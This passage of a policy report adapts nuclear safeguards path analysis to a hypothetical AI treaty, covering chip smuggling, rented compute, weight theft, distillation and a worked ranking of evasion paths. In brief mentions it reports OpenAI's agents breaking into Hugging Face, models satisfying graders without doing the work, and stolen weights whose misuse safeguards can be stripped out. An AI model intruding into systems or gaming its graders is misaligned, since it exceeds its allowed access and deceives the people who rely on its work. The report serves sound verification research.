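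The prosecutions show what the path looks like in practice. In October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian computer company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the indictment alleges sales to the Chinese government on paperwork naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where no licence was necessary. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. No court has yet tested these allegations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds seemingly legitimate companies and South-East Asian transit points in the records of five such prosecutions. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that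 Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of a newer Nvidia chip, the B300.

Individual cases are large enough to matter for a treaty. Scher and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $31,000. At that price, $300 million would buy some 9,600 chips, enough for a hidden site near the limit of what satellites can detect, and the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 80,000.

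The authorities were slow as well. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began in about October 2023, and they brought charges in March 2026. In the California case, about two years passed between the last alleged shipments and the arrest. Investigators may have known before they said so publicly. Still, a state with a two-year planning horizon could have received its chips and finished training a model before the first indictment.

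In some ways, chips are harder to track under export controls than they would be under a treaty. The US government enforces the controls alone, mostly through paperwork, and has no right to inspect buildings in China. A treaty signed by both countries could give inspectors that right, along with access to manufacturers' records. But the smugglers were mostly companies seeking a profit, and a government trying to break a treaty could put more money and skill into it.

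Smuggled AI chips are hard to spot because so many are traded legally. Thousands of AI servers cross borders lawfully every week, whereas a cylinder of enriched uranium that arrives without papers is suspicious in any port. Some servers are then resold or leased. CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). In response to trade through third countries, the US Commerce Department has announced that shipments of advanced chips to five more countries would need licences, with some exceptions. A treaty would also have to record each resale.

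### Rented computing

A state can also rent foreign chips instead of importing them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of about 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to the end of 2025, some 9 million are available to rent. This estimate excludes the chips of companies that do not rent them out, sales to China, and the computing power set aside for the leading American developers. A run on 10,000 H100e would use about 0.1% of the rentable stock.

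Renting computing power has no good nuclear counterpart. A country that had its uranium enriched abroad would have to physically bring the product home, past customs officers and radiation detectors. After a rented training run, the customer only has to download the weights. The equipment never leaves the provider's declared site, so the equipment count there stays correct.

For the provider's country, the same run is misuse of a declared data centre. Inspectors there could catch it if the country belongs to the treaty and the provider knows who its customers are. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the American government cannot know how China uses American computing power without a rule that makes providers identify their customers. Because a few companies own most of the world's AI compute, such a rule would quickly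 cover much of it. Smaller providers would be harder to cover. They are also harder to include in counts of who owns AI chips, where most of the unidentified chips belong to companies outside the largest.

Rented capacity also complicates the first stage of a path analysis, in which analysts establish what a state already has. ChinaTalk put China's total at about 2.7 million H100e by adding up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds. A colleague estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million, but he admits that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Epoch AI's count of chips that Chinese companies own is lower partly because it leaves out whatever they rent abroad.

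### One run over many sites

Satellites and inspectors are best at finding large sites, so a state might divide a training run among small ones. Chips have to exchange updates constantly during training, and connections between buildings are much slower than connections within a building. Researchers are developing training methods that exchange less data, which would make distance matter less.

Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that such methods would let many data centres work together as one. They warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that training over slow connections could use consumer graphics cards, which most proposals for tracking AI chips leave out.

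This forecast about a technique is weaker evidence than the smuggling figures, which rest partly on court records. Companies' past training runs would not settle the question, because without a treaty, as Scher and Thiergart point out, developers have good reason to put their chips in a few large data centres, where training is more efficient. Covert distributed training would become attractive only once inspectors were in the large sites.

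Dividing a run has drawbacks for the violator too. Suppose a state splits 10,000 chips among ten sites. It needs ten times as many buildings and landlords, more staff who know something about the run, and data connections between the sites. If inspectors have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each site, they have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chance for each site is only 1 per cent, which may be more realistic for sites of 1,000 chips, the combined chance falls to about 10 per cent.

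Inspectors would also learn less from a single discovery than they would in the nuclear case. A secret reprocessing plant has hardly any innocent explanation, but a room with 1,000 AI chips might belong to a university or a small cloud company that failed to register. Inspectors would have to work out from its records and connections whether it was part of something larger.

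## Which paths run through model weights?

A state that cannot get enough chips to train a forbidden model might still obtain one by building on training that has already been done. It could steal a model's weights, download a model that its developer has published, train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, or secretly add abilities to a model it has declared. These paths can need far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

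### Why the accounts still balance

Nuclear accounting works because material cannot be in two places at once. A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 90 kg. If inspectors find 82 kg, then 8 kg, or one significant quantity, is missing.

Suppose a treaty body keeps a register of a model's weights, and the developer declares three copies in three data centres. Someone makes a fourth copy and sends it abroad over a network. Inspectors visit the next day and find three copies, each with the right digital fingerprint. Their findings match the register, although another state now has the model. Even hourly checks of the three copies would not reveal the fourth.

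A government could obtain model weights without stealing them by ordering a developer on its territory to hand over a copy. This would be diversion, but it would not leave the missing material that reveals diversion at a nuclear plant.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the American think tank IAPS, puts the cost of the compute, data and labour behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who copies the weights gets the benefit of that spending for the cost of storing the file. IAPS also points out that the files are terabytes in size, so people can't memorise them or pass them on in conversation as they could an idea, and moving them unnoticed is harder.

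Since counting copies does not work, a treaty would have to control where the weights go. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining them to a few places, such as the data centre where the developer trained the model. They think this may be the only way to monitor how a model is used, because monitoring would have to cover every running copy. The other side would also need to verify that security at these places is strong enough to stop insiders.

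This resembles the seals and cameras the IAEA uses on nuclear stores. But if a seal breaks, inspectors can measure the material again to see whether any is missing, whereas no later measurement can show whether someone copied the weights during an hour's lapse in security.

### Stolen weights

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although leading AI companies had suffered other breaches. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because the owner of a stolen model still has it and may not notice the theft, and a company that does notice may prefer not to announce it.

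People usually discuss how well developers protect their weights in terms of five security levels from a 2024 RAND study, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
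| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

In July 2025 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* judged that no company met SL3. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has its own standard, ASL-3. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), ASL-3 covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover a state that develops a new kind of attack for the purpose, and Anthropic expects to need a higher standard that does.

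The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, concluded in 2026 that well-resourced state-backed attackers can steal model weights and that AI companies cannot currently prevent it. No public test supports or contradicts this judgement about capability.

Work on stronger protection has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is the first version of a standard for the top security level, SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) followed in August with a design for SL5 sites that run trained models. IFP reports that RAND estimated the cost at $37 million to $50 million for a trial facility and $277 million to $345 million for a larger one. The American standards agency NIST also issued draft recommendations in August, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that they are voluntary for private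 companies. Scher and Thiergart warn that security strong enough to stop the most capable states could take many years, so analysts should probably keep theft on the list of possible paths for any state with a strong hacking organisation.

A state that steals weights also needs chips to run them, though not many. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its large open-weight model Kimi K3. At Scher and colleagues' estimate of $31,000 per H100, 64 H100s would cost about $2 million. They would draw less than 0.1 MW, too little for a satellite to pick out the building.

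The thief would also escape the developer's restrictions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many safeguards against misuse are in the weights, so someone who has the weights can remove those safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

Inspectors would struggle to get evidence of theft, because most of it would be on the victim's network, outside the country whose paths they are analysing. In the nuclear system, each state is responsible for guarding its own material against thieves, while safeguards inspectors check that the state keeps its promises. An AI treaty could hardly keep these tasks separate, since one badly guarded data centre would open a path for every state able to break into it.

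### Published weights

Downloading an open-weight model is legal in most places and takes no special skill. A path analysis would therefore list these models with what a state already has, like its declared reactors. Nearly every state has the same open-weight models. How much they shorten a state's path depends on how far they lag behind the best closed models, whose weights the developers keep private.

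| What the comparison covers | Lag of the open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of cyber skills, recent models | 4 to 7 months |
| The same institute's tests through most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |

The first lag equals 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of three months, so its figures do not show the gap closing. The cyber figures do show it closing, and they come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts Chinese models, most of which are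 open, about six and a half months behind American ones.

These lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Epoch AI's estimate of four months could be nearer eight. But it also notes that some private tests access open models through hosting companies that may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

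Averages also hide weak spots. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than the other leading Chinese open model but could not complete the hardest tasks. It helped with the rest without refusing.

Even a lag of a year would fall within the two-year horizon. If nothing else changed, any state could reach a capability that closed models have today by waiting for someone to publish a model that has it. Under a treaty, developers in member states could no longer train and publish stronger models, so the supply would be limited to models people had downloaded before the treaty and any that came from countries outside it.

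Withdrawing published models would achieve little. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises states that depend on foreign AI to keep lawfully obtained weights and enough chips to run them, in case the producing country later restricts access. A state could follow this advice for ordinary reasons and still complete the first half of a path to dangerous capability.

Stopping publication would also meet resistance. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need capable models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified their work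 as an attack.

### Distillation from a model offered as a service

Most closed models are available as a paid service, so another developer can collect large numbers of a model's answers and train its own model on them. Even SL5 security around the weights would not prevent this, because it doesn't require taking the weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models on a large scale, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a question and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

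Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) says that Anthropic named at least seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic attributed another 23 million to Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

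Two days before that report, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

The evidence that somebody collected Claude's answers in bulk is fairly good. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request data and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity. It has not published the underlying data, competes with the companies it accuses, and supports the export controls that the accusations help to justify. Still, it is well placed to count requests to its own service.

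It is much less clear how much the student models gained. The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but neither measures what any model learned. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The original R1 therefore cannot have learned from GPT-5, though later versions of V3 might explain the entry.

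IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to a lead of about eight months over China. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written by a developer of the open model Olmo 3, doubts that distillation is a crucial factor. It estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the February campaigns, assuming each exchange was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long. That much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3 used a set of 20 billion tokens for its own. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

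If the student read 15 trillion tokens in its first stage of training, and each token takes the same compute to learn from at either stage, training on 150 to 400 billion more would add roughly 1 to 3 per cent to the compute. If its exchanges were the same length, the alleged Alibaba campaign would have produced 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Training a single model on all of them would add 10 to 25 per cent. Interconnects published its modest estimate of the benefit before that campaign, so the estimate may not apply to it.

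The student still needs its own first stage of training, unless the state starts from an open-weight model. Distillation also covers less of post-training than it used to, because developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and learning from the results. Interconnects explains that generating the attempts takes most of the compute and that another model cannot do it for the student. IFP adds that a student much smaller than its teacher benefits less from distillation.

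Kimi K3 may show both the benefits and the limits of distillation. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. According to IFP, the White House says that Moonshot also used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, rented through cloud services. If both claims are true, this path combined distillation with a large amount of foreign computing power, and Kimi K3 was still well behind the American models on the hardest cyber tasks.

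Providers can make distillation harder. On 12 October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extract, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic measured this itself and could count only the attempts it can see. Blocking accounts would not stop every route, since Anthropic also alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

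A treaty body would find most of the evidence in the providers' records, as it would with rented chips. A provider can see an unusual volume of similar requests, but not what the customer does with the answers.

### Post-training a declared model

A state could declare a permitted model, let inspectors test it, and then train a copy further at a site they do not know about. The declared copy would still match its fingerprint and its test results.

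Uranium enrichment is a good parallel. Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is in the early stages, because the plant has to process so much material to remove the uranium-238. By the standard formula, enriching uranium to 4 per cent for a power reactor takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, so a state that diverts reactor fuel has only about a quarter of the work left.

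Post-training can leave even less to detect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. A run at that limit would take about 3 per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and 100 H100s could finish it in 12 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers how to monitor uses of thousands of chips over several months, so a run this small would fall far outside its scope.

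Some abilities may take much more compute. IFP describes the reinforcement learning behind leading American models as compute-intensive. If the forbidden ability requires that kind of training, the state still needs a large data centre, which inspectors have a better chance of finding.

The table compares the training that remains on each path. The percentages for distillation and post-training are rough calculations rather than measurements.

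| Path | Training still needed | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights of a forbidden model | None | 0% |
| Published weights that already have the ability | None | 0% |
| Distillation into a model the state already has | Training on the collected answers, plus any reinforcement learning | About 1 to 3% of the student's first stage for the February campaigns, and up to 25% for Alibaba's |
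| Undeclared post-training | One further run | 3% of DeepSeek-V3 for a run at the draft treaty's limit, possibly much more with heavy reinforcement learning |

Inspectors who test a declared model need to know what it can do when tested and what it could do after a modest amount of further training. A treaty could require a margin below the forbidden ability, so that a model just short of that ability would not comply.

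### The comparison with undeclared import

The closest nuclear equivalent to stealing weights is secretly importing plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already usable in a weapon. The Jülich group's software ranked this path first for its hypothetical state.

Obtaining model weights from abroad resembles obtaining weapons-usable nuclear material from abroad, both in what the violator gains and in what inspectors in its territory can see. In either case, the state skips the expensive part of the programme, and its declared facilities look the same afterwards. Even a state with hardly any industry of its own can take this path, and the best evidence is likely to come from outside its borders. The state must still build a bomb from the material or have the chips to run the model.

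The comparison between plutonium and model weights fails on the supplier's side. Plutonium that reaches one country is missing from another, where an audit may reveal the loss, but copying weights leaves the original in place. Plutonium also has to be physically moved across borders. A state that obtains 8 kg of plutonium has only 8 kg, whereas a state with one copy of a model can make a thousand and give them to its allies.

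Stolen designs are a better match for stolen weights because both are easy to copy. The Dutch still had their centrifuge information after Khan stole it, and his network could pass it on more than once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly compares controls on chips to controls on fissile material, and the protection of weights to the protection of other sensitive information. But Pakistan still had to build its centrifuges and run them for years before it had enough uranium for a bomb, whereas someone who steals the weights of a forbidden model already has the finished product.

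Stolen model weights are harder to recover than smuggled plutonium, even after inspectors catch the violator. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium, compare it with what the supplier lost, and ship it back. A government that hands over a disk of stolen weights cannot prove that it has no other copy.

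## Which paths run through data, research methods and people?

A state that cannot steal or download a forbidden model has to train one. Besides chips, it needs training data, a training method, and people who can make a large run work. It could obtain any of these in secret, but none of them produces a model without computing power. A route through data, methods or people therefore always joins a path through chips or weights, and may make that path possible, quicker or cheaper.

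### Training data

Much of the text for the first stage of training comes from the web. Programs called crawlers collect it by requesting pages, and website owners can see those requests. Cloudflare, a network company, handles traffic for more than 20 per cent of the web. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report that 52 per cent of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify in June 2026 were for AI training, up from 22 per cent in spring 2025.

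Web text is also becoming harder to get for free. Cloudflare now blocks training crawlers by default on new sites, and publishers have signed more than 50 agreements with AI companies since 2023. Cloudflare sells the tools that publishers use to block crawlers, so it has an interest in presenting web text as scarce.

These requests are weak evidence for inspectors. Another 36 per cent or more come from crawlers that mix training with search and other uses, so a website owner cannot tell why the operator wants the pages. A state could also train on a copy of the web made years ago.

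Tasks for reinforcement learning are harder to get. Each one needs an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a collection of computer code, and a grader that scores the attempts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers, who mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. The interviewees' main difficulty was maintaining quality while making more tasks. Models find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the work, and a model learns nothing from a task it always fails.

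A government could afford these prices. Ten thousand tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute to train on each task, which would add $24 million for all ten thousand.

Buying tasks leaves a record in contracts and payments, but suppliers often sell the same tasks to several developers and don't always know how customers use them. A large order for tasks in breaking into computer networks might look suspicious, but a security company could place the same order.

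A state could avoid suppliers by making its own tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training data that its developers collected from Android, browser and desktop systems running on their own machines, and from public recordings of people and programs at work.

AI models can write tasks too. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways to do this. Each used 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 tasks that passed verification, and about half of the drafts failed. At $10 per million tokens, each verified task would cost less than 30 cents.

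These tasks may be worth less than those developers buy. The experiments trained models with at most 35 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many AI-built copies of websites are too faulty to be useful.

### Unpublished training methods

A better training method can substitute for more chips. Suppose that a forbidden model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train with published methods, and that a state has 1,000 H100s at a hidden site, running at half their top speed. The run would take about 3.2 years, which is longer than a two-year planning horizon. If the state's researchers found a method that needed a tenth of the compute, it would take 117 days.

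With published methods, the state would have needed 10,000 H100s to finish that quickly, and a site of that size is near the smallest that satellites can detect. A tenfold reduction in computing power is large but conceivable, since it would take between seven months and about two years at published rates of progress.

The same method would shorten every path that includes training, whether the state smuggles chips, rents them or misuses a declared data centre. It might also bring the training run below the treaty's compute threshold, so that even a declared run would look lawful. The method would not help a state that steals the finished weights of a forbidden model.

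Many methods spread through publication. In 2024, Shao and colleagues described GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces whatever the successful attempts did. *Envs-FORGE* used it two years later on models from a different developer, and a state could do the same without anyone's permission.

Methods that developers keep secret can still spread through leaks or employees who change jobs. A method may be simple enough to explain in a few pages or a conversation. Researchers in the state could also discover it themselves, and then there would be no import to detect.

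Inspectors could watch what a state's researchers publish, as the IAEA does for nuclear research. Renda and colleagues list ways to defeat this, such as relying on widely available techniques or claiming a legitimate purpose. Claiming a legitimate purpose would be especially easy in AI research, because a method that makes forbidden training cheaper usually also makes lawful training cheaper.

### Specialists and tacit knowledge

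Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody can fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy in documents or computer files.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They write that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. According to an Independent article on their research, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory, because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff.

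Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* documents a case of designers working without this experience. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two test devices failed, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. They failed partly because they were trying new designs and materials, so the case does not show that they would have failed to copy an existing weapon.

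Even with documents that the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed to them from Los Alamos, Soviet scientists needed four years to build the industry and relearn the techniques. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but probably does not stop it.

Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an American experiment that suggests the opposite. Livermore asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they produced a design. But they did not have to build the weapon, which is where tacit knowledge matters most.

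The IAEA counts expertise among a country's technical capabilities, which are one of its six state-specific factors. These capabilities include the country's research and its ability to build enrichment and reprocessing plants by itself (IAEA, 2014). They affect which paths are plausible, but acquiring the expertise is not a separate step on a path.

Estimating expertise is difficult. Renda and colleagues distinguish between countries that already have the infrastructure for a process, countries that could build it, and countries that could become able to build it. Evidence can prove only the first, and the other two always require judgement. Cooley and Moran considered numerical measures for the state-specific factors and concluded that general characteristics of a country cannot be meaningfully quantified.

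An AI treaty would face the same difficulty, because public figures do not establish how many specialists a large training run needs. IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about the pace of AI development in July 2026, but they came from several companies, and the total can't be used to work out how few people could manage one run. The contributor lists in developers' technical reports are not much better, since they name people who took part without identifying who was indispensable.

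The need to acquire tacit knowledge would probably delay an AI programme less than a nuclear one. Dennis reports that American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and had only about 50 people at that level at the height of the Cold War. Weapons designers could rarely test a complete device, whereas AI researchers can try an idea on a small model and have a result within days. But they can learn to keep thousands of chips working together only by using thousands of chips.

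Tools can also replace skill. Dennis notes that a common laboratory technique for copying DNA once depended on a technician with exceptional manual skill, and that laboratories now buy a machine to do it. Software for training models can spread expertise in the same way.

Recruitment might reveal that a state is building a team. Dennis cites reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, to teach the manufacture of detonator electronics. For AI, inspectors could look for specialists who move to a state without an obvious employer there, or who suddenly stop publishing. On the IAEA's scale these would be weak indicators, because AI companies recruit across borders and keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

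### AI systems that do research

A state that is short of specialists might use AI systems for some of their work. According to IFP, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research and development will be fully automated by 2028. The American research organisation METR estimates, using a simple forecasting model, that AI will be able to do more than 99 per cent of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

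The experimental evidence comes largely from the companies. Anthropic found that its models now do much better than people, given the same time, at a task of speeding up the training of an AI model. In another Anthropic experiment, on an open problem in AI safety, the models improved performance by 97 per cent and two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent, each with five to seven days. Two people are a very small comparison group, and a project with a measurable score is easier to automate than deciding what to work on.

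IFP sees limited evidence that this is speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent Mythos models are above the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A shortage of training data could hold progress back, as could the difficulty of extending skills learned on problems with checkable answers to other kinds of work.

For path analysis, whether AI speeds up the leading companies matters less than whether it lets a small, inexperienced team do what once took a large, experienced one. That could happen without any acceleration at those companies, and neither set of tests measures it. If the only capable models were closed, a state would have to use them through a provider, which might notice and refuse. Once an open-weight model could do the work, every state with enough chips to run it would have the same help.

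A state that replaced half its team with software would shorten its path and also halve the number of people who could expose it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblowers and staff interviews among its layers of verification, and notes that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

### Separate steps or changes to other steps?

An AI version of the Jülich group's network could have nodes for state-controlled chips, a trained model and a model after post-training. Data, methods and people would affect how hard it is to move between nodes, much as a stolen centrifuge design lowers the grades for clandestine enrichment.

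Adding nodes for data, research methods and people would mostly create duplicate paths that lead inspectors to the same chips and buildings. With three ways to obtain each input, every path that involves training would split into 27 versions, so 100 such paths would become 2,700.

The table shows where each input would go.

| Input | What it shortens | Who might notice | Place in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
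| Web text | First stage of training | Website owners | None, since nearly every state can get it |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Post-training | Suppliers, unless the state makes its own | Lower grades for difficulty and cost |
| Unpublished method | Every training step | Possibly nobody | Lower grades for time and cost, and sometimes a new arrow |
| Specialists | Large training runs | Former employers and colleagues | Lower grades for difficulty and time |
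| AI systems that do research | Work that specialists would do | The provider, if the state uses a closed model | Lower grade for difficulty |

Changing the grades is not always enough. In the example with 1,000 H100s, analysts would have left out the hidden training run because it took 3.2 years, but the new method would put it back on the list. Analysts should therefore consider methods and expertise when they test whether a path is plausible, before they grade its steps.

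They also cannot lower a grade to account for a method they have not heard of. One remedy would be to repeat the whole analysis assuming that training takes a third or a tenth of the compute, and see which paths appear or move up the ranking. Inspectors could then put some effort into those paths before they have any evidence of a new method.

Some data might deserve its own node. If a forbidden ability depended on unpublished laboratory results that only a few institutions held, every path to that ability would pass through those results. Inspectors would then know which institutions to watch, although someone could still copy the results without leaving a gap in the institutions' records.

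## How would one state's AI paths be ranked?

Suppose State A has signed a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and forbids members to possess a model that could pass an agreed test of dangerous ability. With current methods, training such a model from scratch takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. State A has declared one data centre with 20,000 H100s. It has good engineers and a strong hacking organisation, but it makes no AI chips. The treaty's analysts look two years ahead.

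State A and the grades that follow are invented. In a 2015 article in INMM's *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*, the Jülich group needed software to rank the paths of its own hypothetical state. Five AI paths are few enough to rank by hand, which makes it easier to see where each result comes from.

### Five paths and their grades

Each step gets three grades, for difficulty, time and cost, on a scale from 0 (easy, quick or cheap) to 3. The step's weight is the mean of the three grades.

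| Path | Step | Difficulty | Time | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run | Train in the declared data centre | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Stolen weights | Steal a closed model | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Stolen weights | Post-train it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Open weights | Post-train a published model | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Removed chips | Take chips from the declared data centre | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
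| Removed chips | Build a hidden site | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Removed chips | Train there | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Smuggled chips | Import chips secretly | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Smuggled chips | Build a hidden site | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Smuggled chips | Train there | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

State A already has the chips and staff for the undeclared run. A tenth of the data centre could do the training in about 58 days at half speed, so the state's main tasks would be to falsify the records and put off some paying customers.

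Stealing a closed model is very hard, but it is quick and costs little. The treaty forbids everyone to have a model with the dangerous capability, so the stolen model falls slightly short of it, and State A has to add the rest through post-training. A published model falls further short. Downloading it doesn't count as a step, but State A's researchers do not yet know how to add the missing capability.

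A hidden site would need about 1,000 chips, which could do the training in 117 days. State A could take the chips from its own data centre or buy them through intermediaries, though buying them would take longer and cost more.

The example leaves out distillation and rented foreign computing to stay short. A real analysis would include them, since Listner and colleagues want every plausible path listed in case an unattractive one turns out to matter strategically.

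### Which paths would be worth taking?

The length of a path is the sum of its weights, and its value *d* is the length of the shortest path divided by its own length. The undeclared run is the shortest path, with a length of 1.00, so its value is 1. The stolen-weights path has a length of 1.33 + 0.67 = 2.00 and a value of 0.5.

To deter State A from a path, inspectors need a probability of detection above *d* / (*d* + *b*), where *b* is what State A loses if caught. Here *b* is 1, so State A would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from succeeding on its easiest path. For stolen weights, *d* is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or 33 per cent.

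Suppose that inspectors have an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting each step in the table. Their chance of missing both steps of the stolen-weights path is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they have a 36 per cent chance of detecting at least one. On a three-step path, their chance of missing every step falls to 0.512, and their chance of detecting at least one rises to 49 per cent.

For stolen weights, State A's expected gain is 0.5 × 0.64 − 1 × 0.36 = −0.04, slightly worse than the 0 it gets by complying.

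| Path | Length | Value *d* | Detection needed | Detection achieved | State A's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 20% | +0.60 |
| Stolen weights | 2.00 | 0.50 | 33% | 36% | −0.04 |
| Open weights | 2.33 | 0.43 | 30% | 20% | +0.14 |
| Removed chips | 4.67 | 0.21 | 18% | 49% | −0.38 |
| Smuggled chips | 5.33 | 0.19 | 16% | 49% | −0.39 |

State A would gain by making an undeclared run or by post-training a published model. The inspectors deter it from the other three paths, though only narrowly in the case of stolen weights.

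Long paths are easier to deter because they are worth less to the state and give inspectors more chances to notice something. On the smuggling path, the lower value would be enough alone, and the extra chances of detection would almost be enough alone. If smuggling had only one detectable step, inspectors would have a detection probability of 20 per cent and would need only 16. If it were as valuable as the undeclared run, they would need a probability above 50 per cent and would have 49.

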